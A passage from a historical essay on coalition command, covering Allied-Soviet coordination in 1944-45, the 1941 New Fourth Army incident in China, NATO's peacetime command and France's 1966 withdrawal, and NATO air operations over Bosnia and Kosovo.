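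A reference article from EBSCO correctly notes that no Soviet offensive immediately accompanied the invasion. The delay could have mattered, because German reinforcements from the east would have been most dangerous in the first weeks. But the Western Allies were also late, and two weeks is a reasonable reading of "about the same time", so both sides broadly did what they had promised.

The bargain required very little of either government, since each wanted to attack Germany that summer for its own reasons. Neither could pretend to have launched an offensive on that scale, so they could hold each other to a date without seeing each other's plans.

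Once Eisenhower had permission to contact Stalin, he sent his deputy, Tedder, to Moscow in January 1945. Stalin wrote to Roosevelt on 15 January that the new Soviet offensive would make the Germans split their reserves and give up their attack in the west. He overstated its effect a little, because the Germans had already lost in the Ardennes, although they were still attacking in Alsace.

### American bombers in Ukraine

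The Americans came closest to basing a fighting force on Soviet territory with a project called Frantic. Their bombers would take off from Italy or England, hit targets in eastern Europe, land in Ukraine to refuel and rearm, and bomb again on the way home. Industry was moving east, and some of the new plants were too far away for bombers to reach and return. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Poltava Debacle* describes the main goals as political. Roosevelt wanted a cooperative relationship with Stalin, and the American air chiefs hoped that success in Ukraine would lead to bases in Siberia. Royal Air Force officers considered the project something of a stunt.

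Deane raised the idea in Moscow in October 1943. Within two days the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave his "approval in principle", which the Americans mistook for a decision. Stalin seemed to agree at Tehran, and Molotov repeated in December that his staff had no objection in principle, but nothing happened. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, work began only after Stalin told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, on 2 February 1944 that he favoured it. Stalin promised six airfields, but the Americans got three, farther east than they wanted.

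The Soviets limited the American ground staff to 1,200 and delayed their visas until Deane got approval for a group visa. They also wanted to control the Americans' operational communications but eventually gave way. An American general commanded the American staff at the bases and reported to Deane, while the Soviets remained responsible for defending the airfields.

The first bombers arrived from Italy on 2 June, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Shuttle Raids to Russia*. A second force flew in from England on 21 June. Early the next morning, the Germans bombed the airfield at Poltava and destroyed or damaged 47 of the 73 B-17 bombers there, according to WW2 Aerial Recon Studies' *Operation Frantic*. The Americans flew only seven shuttle missions, the last in September.

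Even after the Soviets agreed to a base, the Americans could not use it freely. During the Warsaw rising of 1944, Deane reported that the Soviets would cooperate in supplying the Polish fighters only under a prearranged plan, which he had to work out with the British and the Red Army staff. According to Time's *Exasperation in Moscow*, he concluded in his postwar memoir that the Soviets had behaved as allies only when it suited them. That judgment fits Frantic well but is less fair to the offensive of June 1944.

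### A line in the air

The Allied and Soviet air forces soon had to avoid hitting each other. On 7 November 1944, American fighters sent to attack Germans on a road farther south mistakenly struck a Soviet column near Niš, Yugoslavia. Soviet fighters took off to defend it, and both sides lost aircraft. The American flight leader went on leave without reporting the incident, according to *The 1944 Air Battle Over Niš* (2025), so the American command learned of it three days later, when Soviet general Aleksei Antonov contacted Deane.

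Harriman apologized in December and offered to send liaison officers to the Soviet army group in the area. Stalin refused, according to Wikipedia's *Air battle over Niš*, because the two sides had by then drawn a line between their air operations. The line certainly suited him better, because it kept American officers out of a Soviet headquarters. But it could protect troops only from pilots who knew their own position, and the pilots over Niš had not known theirs.

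### Eisenhower's message to Stalin

By the end of March 1945 the ground armies were approaching each other too. Eisenhower had once regarded Berlin as his final objective, but he now meant to drive through central Germany to Leipzig, meet the Red Army there and cut the country in two. On 28 March he sent Stalin this plan through the Allied missions in Moscow and asked for Stalin's plans in return. It was his first direct communication with the Soviet leader, according to RealClearHistory's *Hitler's Final Hours in Ruins of Berlin* (2017).

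The British chiefs thought Eisenhower had exceeded his powers. According to *The Drive to the Elbe*, a chapter in Pogue's official history, they wanted the missions to hold back any further details until the CCS had discussed the matter. Churchill protested that Eisenhower's procedure apparently settled the fortunes of a million British troops without reference to British authority. He also disliked the plan itself, telling Roosevelt that if the Red Army took Berlin as well as Vienna, the Soviets might believe they had done most to win the war, which could cause serious trouble later.

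The American chiefs replied that Eisenhower had used a proper channel because he had written to Stalin as head of the Soviet armed forces, not as head of state. They added that anyone who sought a decision below Stalin's level met endless delays. The first argument was rather weak, since Stalin held both positions and Berlin mattered to him in both. The second was much stronger, since Deane had waited months for airfields. The dispute among the Western Allies had also lasted eight days by then, and the front was changing from one day to the next.

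Paragraph 7 covered what the CCS would tell Eisenhower about Soviet plans but not what he could tell Moscow about his own, so it left the question unsettled. One senior SHAEF officer believed the permission of December 1944 was sufficient authority. SHAEF nevertheless told its staff in April 1945 to address future messages to the Soviet high command rather than to Stalin, to avoid political objections.

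Eisenhower disclosed his real plan to Stalin, who quickly agreed with it and said that Berlin had lost its strategic importance. The British rightly found the speed of his answer suspicious. The answer was misleading, and Soviet troops took the city about a month later.

This probably did not keep the Western Allies from taking Berlin. When they crossed the Rhine, they were about 250 miles from the city, and on 7 April Eisenhower estimated that the Soviet lines were only 35 miles from it. General Bradley estimated that advancing from the Elbe to Berlin might result in 100,000 casualties. The Allies had agreed at Yalta in February that Berlin would lie inside the Soviet occupation zone, as The Past's *Endgame WWII* explains, so the Western troops would have had to give up most of what they took. Eisenhower offered to change his plan if the CCS decided that Berlin's political value outweighed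 the military case against taking it, but they apparently never took up the question.

In his essay for the U.S. Army, Pogue concludes that Eisenhower halted short of Berlin and Prague for military reasons only. This is convincing for Berlin, but Eisenhower did consider politics. He pressed Montgomery to hurry to the Baltic coast, partly to keep Soviet troops out of Schleswig-Holstein, and a British column reached Wismar a few hours before the Red Army.

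Elsewhere the Americans mostly stopped at lines chosen in advance. They halted on the Elbe and its tributary the Mulde, and sent only patrols beyond the Mulde. On 25 April some of these patrols met Soviet troops. Eisenhower and the Soviet high command agreed on another line through western Czechoslovakia.

### China: one army on paper

The Chinese Nationalists and Communists nominally shared a command. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, put destroying the Communists ahead of fighting Japan until he was forced into a "united front" with them in late 1936. In 1937 the Communists organized most of their troops into two forces, the Eighth Route Army in the north and the New Fourth Army around the lower Yangtze. Both formally belonged to the Nationalist army but kept Communist officers, according to The China Project's *The New Fourth Army Incident* (2021). The Communist liaison, Zhou Enlai,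 lived in Chiang's wartime capital, but EBSCO's article on the same incident says he had little influence with Chiang.

Chiang appointed Ye Ting to command the New Fourth Army. Ye's deputy, Xiang Ying, held much of the real power as a senior Communist and took political direction from the party's headquarters at Yan'an. As the Communists expanded north of the Yangtze without permission, they clashed with Nationalist troops.

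In October 1940 the Nationalist command ordered the Communist armies to withdraw north of the Yellow River within a month. According to the party's account, reproduced in China Daily's *Jan 6, 1941* (2011), the Communists rejected the order but promised to move their troops in southern Anhui province north across the Yangtze. On 9 December Chiang ordered the New Fourth Army's units south of the Yangtze, including its headquarters, to cross by the end of the year. But Benton (1992) found in *Maogate at Maolin* that the Communist leadership in Yan'an had told the headquarters on 21 November that it could wait one or two months, so Xiang had different deadlines from two superiors.

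His column of more than 9,000 left on 4 January 1941, a few days after Chiang's deadline. It went south-east through the mountains near Maolin, where Nationalist troops surrounded and destroyed it. Lai's *A War Within a War* (2013) puts the Communist dead at about 9,000. This seems too high, since it would be nearly the whole column, and Benton records prisoners and survivors.

Chiang called Xiang's march a rebellion, and a few Chinese writers agree that Xiang meant to go south and fight independently. Most Communist historians accuse him of leaving too late and taking an unauthorized route. Benton argues that both the timing and the route matched directives from Yan'an, although Chinese historians dispute whether the one dated 23 December is genuine. In the summary of an earlier article, *The South Anhui Incident*, he says that Xiang favoured closer cooperation with the Nationalists than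 other Communists did. Xiang delayed because he did not want to give up his base.

The government imprisoned Ye and disbanded the New Fourth Army. Mao (1941), in *Order and Statement on the Southern Anhwei Incident*, blamed a "pro-Japanese clique" for the attack. The Communists made further cooperation conditional on twelve demands, according to a March 1941 report in the Marxists Internet Archive. The united front survived in name. Lai describes the incident as the largest and last armed conflict between the two parties during the war with Japan.

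### Why the looser alliance held better

Suspicious partners could easily share aims, dates and boundaries, because they all wanted to defeat the same enemy and each could soon see whether the other had attacked on time or crossed a line. Supplies were riskier to share, but recipients used American equipment against Germany long before they could have turned it against the United States. Partners were more reluctant to share plans, intelligence and access to bases, which would still be useful to a rival after the war, or to lend troops, which meant losing some of their power to protect them. Eisenhower disclosed his plan to Stalin in 1945 partly because their armies were about to collide, and even then Stalin did not disclose his own.

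Geography also helped the alliance in Europe. German forces separated the Western and Soviet armies until the last two weeks of the war, whereas the Nationalist and Communist armies in China held neighbouring territory that both parties wanted to govern. Xiang had to march past Nationalist divisions to reach the agreed side of the Yangtze.

The common command in China probably made matters worse. Chiang was nominally Xiang's commander, so he could call it rebellion when Xiang was a few days late. Stalin had no such authority over the Western Allies, so when they landed in early June 1944 instead of May, he could complain but not punish them.

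## 1949 to 1967: NATO builds a peacetime command and France leaves it

SHAEF closed in July 1945, and for several years nobody commanded the Western armies in Europe as a whole. On 4 April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European states signed the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding document, because they feared the Soviet Union.

### A promise without a commander

In the North Atlantic Treaty, the members promise to build up their capacity to resist attack and to consult whenever one of them feels threatened. Under Article 5, they regard an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". One government might send an army corps and another only ammunition, and both could claim to have met this obligation.

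American senators had insisted on this latitude because they did not want a treaty to commit the country to war without Congress's approval. Britain, France and the Benelux countries had gone further in the Brussels Treaty of 1948, promising each other all the military aid in their power.

The North Atlantic Treaty does not mention a vote on whether an armed attack has taken place, although CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*, a think-tank commentary, describes the allies as holding one. In practice the allies look for consensus in the North Atlantic Council, but Article 5 obliges them to act "individually" as well as together, so a government need not wait for the others before it sends help.

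The treaty created the Council and required it to set up a defence committee and any other bodies it needed. It did not provide for a commander or a joint staff. The members added those later by separate agreements, so a state could leave the command and stay in the alliance. A state could leave the alliance itself only by giving a year's notice once the treaty was 20 years old.

### From committees to a supreme commander

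For its first year and a half NATO had only committees. The members' chiefs of staff formed a Military Committee, which met rarely. Between meetings, a Standing Group of American, British and French officers directed the planning. Gregory Pedlow, the historian of NATO's European headquarters, describes both bodies in *Forging the weapon* (NATO, 2012). The British chiefs had hoped to carry on the wartime Combined Chiefs of Staff (CCS) but knew the other members would not accept it.

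At the first Council meeting, Portugal asked unsuccessfully for a larger Standing Group. The group's secretary, the American colonel Charles Donnelly, found the idea "horrifying", since even the two members of the CCS had struggled to agree on difficult questions. The other nine members could send representatives, but the American general on the Standing Group advised giving them "the handshaking treatment and little else". These nine members were in much the same position as the Dutch and Australians in 1942.

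At first, NATO had nobody who could command its forces in a war. In October 1949 the French defence minister asked whether the five regional planning groups might become commands, and his American counterpart replied that the United States was not ready for that. The Brussels Treaty states had a headquarters at Fontainebleau, but Field Marshal Montgomery only chaired its committee of commanders. He often quarrelled with the designated land commander, de Lattre, who had led the French army in Alsace in 1945. Montgomery had already told London that a chairman would be useless and that the West needed a supreme commander with full powers. In June 1950 he predicted "appalling and indescribable confusion" if the Russians attacked.

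Ten days later North Korea invaded South Korea. The American government feared a similar attack in Germany, which was also divided, and went from resisting a European command to demanding one. On 26 September, in a communiqué published by NATO (1950), the Council agreed to create an integrated force under a supreme commander with enough authority to train and organize the national units in peacetime as well as in war. According to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department, the ministers asked the Defence Committee to work out exactly what peacetime powers he would have and where he could use them.

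The plan then stalled over Germany. The Americans wanted West German divisions, but the French, five years after the German occupation, would accept only small German units inside a European army. On 31 October George Marshall, now the American defence secretary, shocked his colleagues by refusing to settle the command until they agreed on a German contribution. Donnelly wondered in his diary whether he was taking part in "the biggest flop of the century". In December the allies agreed in principle to German combat teams of about 6,000 men, and on the 19th the Council appointed Eisenhower as Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR).

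The British chiefs had briefly considered asking for Montgomery as an interim commander. They decided that an American would be better because they thought appointing one would do more than anything else to draw the United States into Europe.

### Who gave SACEUR his orders and his troops

Eisenhower opened his headquarters, SHAPE (Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe), near Paris on 2 April 1951. On paper he answered to the Standing Group, which answered to the Military Committee, which answered to the Council. Ismay, Churchill's former military assistant, became NATO's first secretary general in 1952. The Council went into permanent session that year, but Ismay explains in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* that it remained a council of governments. An ambassador in Paris could not agree to anything his government opposed.

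SACEUR had more influence than this chain suggests, because he often advised the political leaders who were supposed to direct him. The Military Committee seldom met, and many members resented the Standing Group. According to NATO's own history of its military structure, this helped make SACEUR the main source of military advice to the alliance's political leaders.

The members placed their forces in three categories:

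- *Assigned* forces came under SACEUR's operational command or control while the alliance was still at peace. Most of the troops facing the Soviet army in Germany belonged here.
- *Earmarked* forces stayed under national command, but their governments had agreed to hand them over later, normally in a crisis or a war.
- *National* forces included troops for home defence and for colonies, and SACEUR could not count on them at all.

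An American paper of 1950, also published by the Office of the Historian, had asked governments for firm commitments of the first two kinds. Unlike Foch and Wavell, SACEUR had time under these commitments to train with his troops and plan their use before any fighting. But he could only plan on receiving the earmarked forces, because the governments still had to release them.

The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) had limited authority in peacetime, even over forces assigned to him. When Britain announced in January 1951 that it would place troops under Eisenhower, the first SACEUR, the war secretary, John Strachey, told members of Parliament who asked what this meant that British commanders would keep their own courts martial and ministers would remain legally responsible to the House (Hansard, 1951). Air defence later became the main exception. From 1961 SACEUR directed an integrated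 system of radars and fighters day and night, because Soviet bombers could have arrived before governments had time to transfer forces to his command.

Eisenhower built SHAPE as an integrated staff, like his wartime headquarters. According to NATO's *Dwight D. Eisenhower* (2016), he did not allow officers there to act as representatives of their national ministries. The rule helped the staff work as one body, though it cannot have stopped officers from talking to their governments.

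### SACEUR's second post

In a letter of 19 December 1950, President Truman (1950) also gave Eisenhower operational command of the American army, air force and naval forces in and around Europe, as far as his mission required. Existing American channels would continue to handle routine training and administration, subject to his overriding needs. In 1952 the United States created a single European Command for these forces. Every SACEUR since then has also led that command, according to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* (2024).

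The same general thus answers to the allies, through the Military Committee, as SACEUR and to the president as the American commander. This can save time in a crisis, because he can move American troops on the president's orders before the Council agrees to anything. It also reassures Europeans that the man responsible for defending them has American forces of his own.

The allies have to trust the Supreme Allied Commander to keep his NATO and American posts separate. If the president and the North Atlantic Council gave him conflicting orders about American troops, he would have to obey the president, who keeps full command of them. Eisenhower had faced the same problem during the Second World War, and NATO made the dual role permanent.

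### Two years of argument over posts

Eisenhower had expected the allies to remember what they had learned by 1945, but in February 1951 he wrote to Truman's adviser Averell Harriman, "I was wrong!" He had to satisfy twelve governments, and governments treated commands as prizes.

France had the strongest claim to the overall command in central Europe because it had the most troops there. The French wanted the same general to command the air forces, and they remembered that Britain had held back its fighters in May 1940. But the British and Americans did not want a French army officer controlling their aircraft. Eisenhower kept the region under his own command and appointed separate land, air and naval commanders. He promised the French general Alphonse Juin that only he, Eisenhower, could take the air forces away from the land battle. France got its regional commander in 1953, after SHAPE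 had moved much of the authority over aircraft to an American air deputy.

The Mediterranean command took longer to settle. Britain had long dominated that sea and had just lost a public argument over the Atlantic command, which was to go to an American admiral as NATO's second supreme commander. Churchill, then leader of the opposition, had asked in Parliament whether there were no British admirals capable of the job. Britain demanded an independent Mediterranean command. The Americans had the stronger fleet there and refused to put it under a foreign officer, especially if it might carry atomic weapons. Greece and Turkey, which joined NATO in February 1952, would not serve under an Italian general or under each other.

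By March 1953 the allies had divided command in the Mediterranean so that everyone got something. Lord Mountbatten became NATO's naval commander there, equal in rank to the American admiral in charge of the southern region. An American general took command of the Greek and Turkish land forces. But the US Sixth Fleet, by far the most powerful force in the area, came under a new NATO headquarters led by an American officer, outside Mountbatten's control. *Forging the weapon* concludes that the arrangement made sense only politically. It would probably have worked badly in a war, because two commands had overlapping duties in the same sea. But the allies were at peace, so they could argue about it for two years without losing a battle, which they could not have done in 1918 or 1942.

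### The European army that France proposed and rejected

In October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed merging the armies of western Europe to avoid creating a separate German army. On 27 May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community (EDC).

Each country would supply units of roughly division size, about 13,000 men, and mixed corps headquarters would command several nationalities. The soldiers would wear one uniform. A nine-person commissariat would recruit and equip them from a common budget, while a council of ministers from the six states would make the main political decisions, many of them unanimously. Members could keep national troops mainly for overseas territories and for certain police and ceremonial duties. The European divisions would come under SACEUR once they were ready.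 The North Atlantic Council had welcomed the plan at Lisbon in February 1952 and described the EDC as working within NATO and reinforcing it, according to the communiqué in *Foundations of the Alliance and NATO*.

Supporters of the proposed European army argued that it would let Germans help defend Europe without a German general staff or a German minister who could deploy divisions alone. They expected common purchasing to save money, and many hoped that a common army would lead to a common government. The plan also made sense for military command, because a member could not easily recall its troops in the middle of a battle if they depended on a European budget and supply system.

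Many French politicians opposed the plan for a European army. Gaullists objected to giving up a national army that was centuries old, and Communists objected to arming Germans against the Soviet Union. Others noted that Britain would not join, which would leave France alone with Germany in the new army while many of France's best soldiers were fighting in Indochina. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned in December 1953 that if the plan failed, the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy, but the threat seems to have won few votes.

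On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to end the debate without considering the treaty. Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister, had failed to persuade the other five signatories to change it, and he did not make the vote a question of confidence in his government. Four of the six had already ratified it.

Within two months the allies had agreed on a replacement, which the table compares with the EDC.

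| Subject | European Defence Community, 1952 | Settlement of October 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| German troops | In a European army | In a German army, with all its combat forces assigned to NATO |
| Money and equipment | Common budget and purchasing | Each state pays for and equips its own forces |
| Forces outside the arrangement | Mainly those for overseas territories | Those that NATO accepts as suitable for national command |
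| Britain | Not a member | Keeps four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent |
| SACEUR's role | Receives European divisions when they are ready | Gains new powers over where assigned forces go and how they are used |

West Germany also promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and it joined NATO in May 1955.

SACEUR now decided where assigned forces on the continent would be stationed, after consulting the governments and getting their agreement. Members needed his consent to redeploy these forces or use them in operations on the continent. He could also inspect them and coordinate their supplies. He exercised these powers under political guidance from the Council. The allies had given their American commander some of the control over Germany that France had wanted a European ministry to have.

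The new powers covered only movements within the continent, so a government could still take troops away from Europe for its own wars. In 1955 and 1956 France sent several of its NATO divisions to Algeria. The EDC would have made this harder, though probably not impossible, since its treaty also allowed for overseas emergencies. Its six member governments would also still have had to bargain in a crisis over how to use their single army.

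### Nuclear weapons

A government that lent a brigade to an allied commander risked losing the brigade, but a commander's decision to use nuclear weapons could bring retaliation on every member's cities. Retaliation could come within hours, and later within minutes, so no government could expect time to appeal the decision. Yet if fifteen governments had to agree before the alliance used nuclear weapons, the threat might not deter an attack.

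The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. Later amendments allowed the sharing of information and training but kept the warheads in American custody. In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to store warheads in Europe for SACEUR to use in war. Several allies bought aircraft, artillery and missiles to deliver the warheads, which American soldiers guarded.

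The 60 Thor missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963 show how the two-key system worked. Britain owned and operated the missiles, but an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a launch. Italy and Turkey had similar arrangements for Jupiter missiles. But an ally's key gave it no power over weapons kept elsewhere. If Britain refused to launch its Thors, the American president could still order an attack from the United States.

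American custody of nuclear weapons was sometimes weaker in practice than on paper. In 1960 members of the congressional committee on atomic energy visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs already loaded. At one base, a single American sentry with a rifle guarded them. The US government began fitting weapons with electronic locks that required a code from the American chain of command.

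SACEUR's two posts also mattered for nuclear weapons. The Council could ask for these weapons and SACEUR could plan for them, but only the US president could release the American ones, and the release would reach SACEUR in his role as an American commander. NATO's commander therefore depended on one member's government for his most powerful weapons.

The allies asked at least to be consulted. Under guidelines agreed at Athens in 1962, the United States and Britain would consult them before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances permitted. The allies would have no veto, and in a surprise attack they would probably not be consulted. Given the speed of missiles, Washington probably could not have promised much more without making its nuclear threat less believable.

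The most ambitious attempt to share control was the multilateral force, which American officials developed from 1960. The later plan called for 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles, jointly owned and crewed by several nationalities. The mixed crews would prevent any one country from taking a ship, and the force would give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without its building its own bomb. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew in 1964 and 1965 to test the idea, and the crew worked together reasonably well.

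The American veto over firing was a bigger obstacle to the proposed multilateral nuclear force than its crews were. The Europeans would be paying for a share in missiles they could not use without Washington's consent. France opposed the force and Britain was reluctant. West Germany was its strongest supporter, but this did not win over the other allies or the Soviet Union. President Johnson stopped pressing for it in December 1964. Two years later NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discussed targets, weapons and guidelines. The group gave the allies more influence over nuclear plans but did not change who had custody of the weapons or who gave the final order to fire them.

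### De Gaulle's case against integration

Charles de Gaulle, who had defied Eisenhower over Strasbourg in 1945, returned to power in France in 1958. That September he proposed that the United States, Britain and France jointly decide global strategy, including the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower, now president, would not agree to a formal three-power body that excluded the other allies.

De Gaulle then withdrew France from the command step by step. In March 1959 he announced that France's Mediterranean fleet would no longer come under NATO in war. Eisenhower replied with a letter appealing for "the fullest and closest cooperation in NATO" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, 1959). De Gaulle also refused to allow American nuclear warheads on French soil without French control over them, so the United States moved about 200 aircraft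 to Britain and Germany. France tested its own bomb in 1960 and took its Atlantic and Channel fleets out of NATO's command in 1963.

At a press conference on 21 February 1966, de Gaulle gave his reasons for going further. He argued that Western Europe was in less danger than in 1949, and that because the Soviet Union could now strike American cities, nobody could be certain that the United States would use nuclear weapons to save European cities. He also warned that integration with American forces might pull Europe into a conflict it had not chosen, since the United States was fighting in Vietnam after wars and crises in Korea and Cuba. Finally, France now had nuclear weapons, and he said their nature ruled out placing them under a foreign commander.

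De Gaulle set out his plans on 7 March in the *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*. France would remain in the alliance and fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression, unless relations between East and West changed fundamentally in the next three years. But it would leave the integrated commands, stop placing forces at NATO's disposal, and recover full sovereignty over its territory, which he considered impaired by the presence of allied troops and their constant use of French airspace. He offered talks on how French and allied forces could cooperate in a war, especially in Germany.

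The New Statesman's introduction to a reprinted article from that month, Todd's *De Gaulle and Nato* (2021), wrongly says that de Gaulle withdrew France from the alliance. The point of the letter was to distinguish the alliance from its command. This distinction had a sound basis in the treaty, which had never required an integrated command.

Johnson replied the same evening that this raised "grave questions" about the relationship between the alliance's responsibilities and its benefits. His longer answer of 22 March, the *Letter from US President Lyndon B. Johnson to General de Gaulle* (1966), disputed de Gaulle's argument about sovereignty. Allied troops had come at France's invitation, under a common plan, and he regarded their presence as an exercise of French sovereignty. He defended integrated command as necessary for deterrence and said that France's place would remain open.

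In private Johnson was angrier. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, recalled in Prospect's *The way we were* that the president made him ask de Gaulle whether the American cemeteries should leave France too. De Gaulle was embarrassed and did not answer. But Johnson decided, as a matter of dignity, that the Americans would leave on time. Eisenhower, by then retired, suggested appointing a French commander for NATO, according to Blakemore on History.com. That would hardly have satisfied de Gaulle, who objected to integration itself as well as to American leadership of it.

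De Gaulle's doubts about the nuclear guarantee were reasonable, but he could safely leave the command partly because the other allies stayed in it. American, British and German divisions still stood between France and the Soviet army, and by defending West Germany they would also have defended France. If West Germany had reasoned the same way and left, French troops might have had no front to join.

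### Leaving the command in peacetime

French forces in Germany left NATO's command on 1 July 1966, and the allies had until 1 April 1967 to remove their bases and headquarters from France. SHAPE moved to Mons in Belgium. The other fourteen members handled integrated defence in a committee without France, which kept its seat on the Council. They also abolished the Standing Group, in which France had been one of three members, and replaced the awkward Mediterranean commands, which the allies had avoided changing since 1953.

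The allies lost supply routes, airfields and depots across France, and much of the depth behind the front in Germany, which would have been extremely dangerous in a war. De Gaulle's earlier threat to leave, over Strasbourg, had worked within days. In 1966 the allies had a year to adjust and chose to do without France.

In August 1967 General Charles Ailleret, chief of the French armed forces, and the American SACEUR, General Lyman Lemnitzer, signed an agreement on what the French corps in Germany would do if war came. If the French government decided to fight, the corps would act mainly as a reserve, ready to counter-attack alongside the allies. It would not hold a permanent sector of the front. The text was secret, but it appears to have offered NATO operational control (OPCON) for agreed missions, but not the wider authority to break up the French force.

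By leaving the command, France kept the right to decide whether to enter a war but gave up its say in how the command was run. NATO had a plan for using French troops but could not be sure of getting them, and a reserve that arrived a few days late might have been little use against a fast Soviet advance. SACEUR also depended on other governments to release the forces they had earmarked for NATO, so France differed less from some of its allies than the quarrel made it seem. The difference was largest for the troops already in Germany, because the other allies had placed theirs under SACEUR before any crisis began.

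France returned to the integrated command in 2009 but stayed out of the Nuclear Planning Group.

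## 1993 to 2014: NATO operations in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya

NATO built its command to meet a Soviet attack, which would have threatened every member. It first used that command in combat in the 1990s, over Bosnia, where no member was under attack. Some governments wanted to bomb, others had peacekeepers on the ground who might face retaliation, and several had little at stake.

### Two keys in Bosnia

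Bosnia, a former Yugoslav republic, had been at war since 1992. The United Nations had a peacekeeping force there, UNPROFOR, and from April 1993 NATO aircraft enforced a ban on military flights. That June the Security Council also allowed air power to support the peacekeepers in and around six towns it had declared "safe areas".

In August 1993 NATO's members agreed to prepare air strikes but left it unclear whether the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, would have to approve them. A senior American official said that the agreement "may or may not mean that". According to The Independent's *Bosnia*, the agreement did require his approval, and France would probably not have accepted it otherwise. The UN and NATO each had to agree before aircraft attacked, a "dual key" arrangement similar to the one for the Thor missiles in England.

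UN commanders could request air strikes after an attack on a safe area or a breach of the flight ban, as a British minister explained in Hansard, but Boutros-Ghali, in New York, kept the decision for himself. In 1994 he let his representative in the region, Yasushi Akashi, decide on close air support, which meant attacks to protect peacekeepers in immediate danger. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Akashi vetoed several requests from Lieutenant General Rupert Smith, UNPROFOR's British commander.

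Akashi had reason to be careful because UNPROFOR's troops were lightly armed and scattered. When NATO bombed targets near the Bosnian Serb headquarters at Pale in May 1995, the Serbs took peacekeepers hostage. The United States, which pressed hardest for bombing, had no ground troops in Bosnia for the Serbs to seize. The UN key therefore gave some protection to the governments that had troops there.

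Bosnian Serb forces captured the safe area of Srebrenica on 11 July 1995 and then murdered thousands of its men and boys. Former officials and commanders discussed the failure to protect the town at a conference twenty years later. According to the report published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), they agreed that the cumbersome dual-key system had hampered an effective response. The former Dutch defence minister Joris Voorhoeve, whose country's peacekeepers had been in the town, criticised the governments' lack of will as much as the procedure. He said that air power could have deterred the Serbs, but that nobody had applied the threat systematically before August 1995.

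After Srebrenica the Americans wanted to bypass Boutros-Ghali, Akashi and the French general Bernard Janvier, who commanded all the UN troops in the region, and let Smith call in the aircraft. They got only part of what they wanted. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 July 1995 from the Secretary-General* (1995), Boutros-Ghali kept the dual key but gave Janvier the UN's decision on air strikes. Janvier also received authority over close air support, which he could delegate to Smith.

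NATO began a sustained bombing campaign on 30 August 1995, and the warring parties agreed on peace terms in November. Transferring the UN's authority to approve air strikes to a military commander helped, because nobody had to wait for a decision from New York. The governments had also changed their minds. In July the North Atlantic Council had decided to meet an attack on the safe area of Gorazde with force, and Boutros-Ghali had ordered measures to make his peacekeepers harder to take hostage. A campaign on this scale might still have gone ahead without the transfer, only later, but it probably would not have happened without the political agreement.

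### Choosing targets over Kosovo

On 24 March 1999 NATO began an air war to make Yugoslavia stop its abuses of ethnic Albanians in the Serbian province of Kosovo. The war lasted 78 days by RAND's count. The Security Council had not authorized it, so UN officials had no power to block strikes, and NATO's own members reviewed them instead.

Allied governments influenced the Kosovo air campaign from the planning stage. General Wesley Clark, the SACEUR, had to submit every option to the Council. He recalled in Frontline's *General Wesley Clark* that some governments disliked his first phase, which sent manned aircraft against air defences all over Yugoslavia. They asked for something smaller, so his staff added a plan for a single round of cruise missiles against targets in Kosovo. His air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, was told to expect only two or three nights of bombing.

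The governments then reviewed the targets. Clark started with a short list, and each target took about two weeks to pass through American and NATO channels, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wesley Clark's War*. One early request was to bomb the Interior Ministry in Belgrade. The German general Klaus Naumann, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, saw a hospital 500 or 600 metres away and thought that accidentally hitting the hospital would end the war. The Council reluctantly approved the strike, and on 3 April the bombs hit the intended buildings. But pictures of the damage alarmed the politicians, who insisted on a veto over later targets, according to *War in Europe* (Boyer, Kirk and Young, 2000).

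Short said that senior national representatives had often rushed in to stop an attack when the aircraft were already in the air. Some said that their parliament would not let their own pilots strike the target. Others objected to strikes by American aircraft that had taken off from their soil, so a government could limit the use of another country's forces because it hosted their base.

Short wanted to strike Belgrade hard from the first night. He believed that hunting for tanks in Kosovo wasted his aircraft and came as a relief to the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milosevic. Clark also pushed for heavier bombing, but said no target mattered more than keeping NATO's members in agreement, since it made no sense "to shatter NATO in order to drop a few more bombs". He declined to call the governments' involvement interference. NATO had never fought such a campaign, and he thought everyone was still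 working out the procedures.

The allies were only partly responsible for the slow start. According to a Western diplomat cited in Stars and Stripes' *Gen. Clark and colleagues reflect on his leadership, passion* (2000), the plan called for gradual bombing because the air defences had to be knocked out first. The governments also loosened their restrictions as the war went on. Around the time of NATO's Washington summit in late April, they let the generals attack targets closer to Milosevic, including the state television building, where the bombing killed at least ten civilians.

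Nobody can show that the campaign Short wanted would have ended the war sooner. It might have split the alliance, and several members could have closed their airfields. But the slow pace mainly hurt the Kosovo Albanians, whom Serbian forces were driving from their homes throughout the spring.

### Two orders at Pristina

In early June Milosevic gave in, and NATO prepared to send a peacekeeping force, KFOR, into Kosovo from Macedonia. Its commander, the British lieutenant general Sir Mike Jackson, reported to Clark through Admiral James Ellis, the American head of NATO's southern command.

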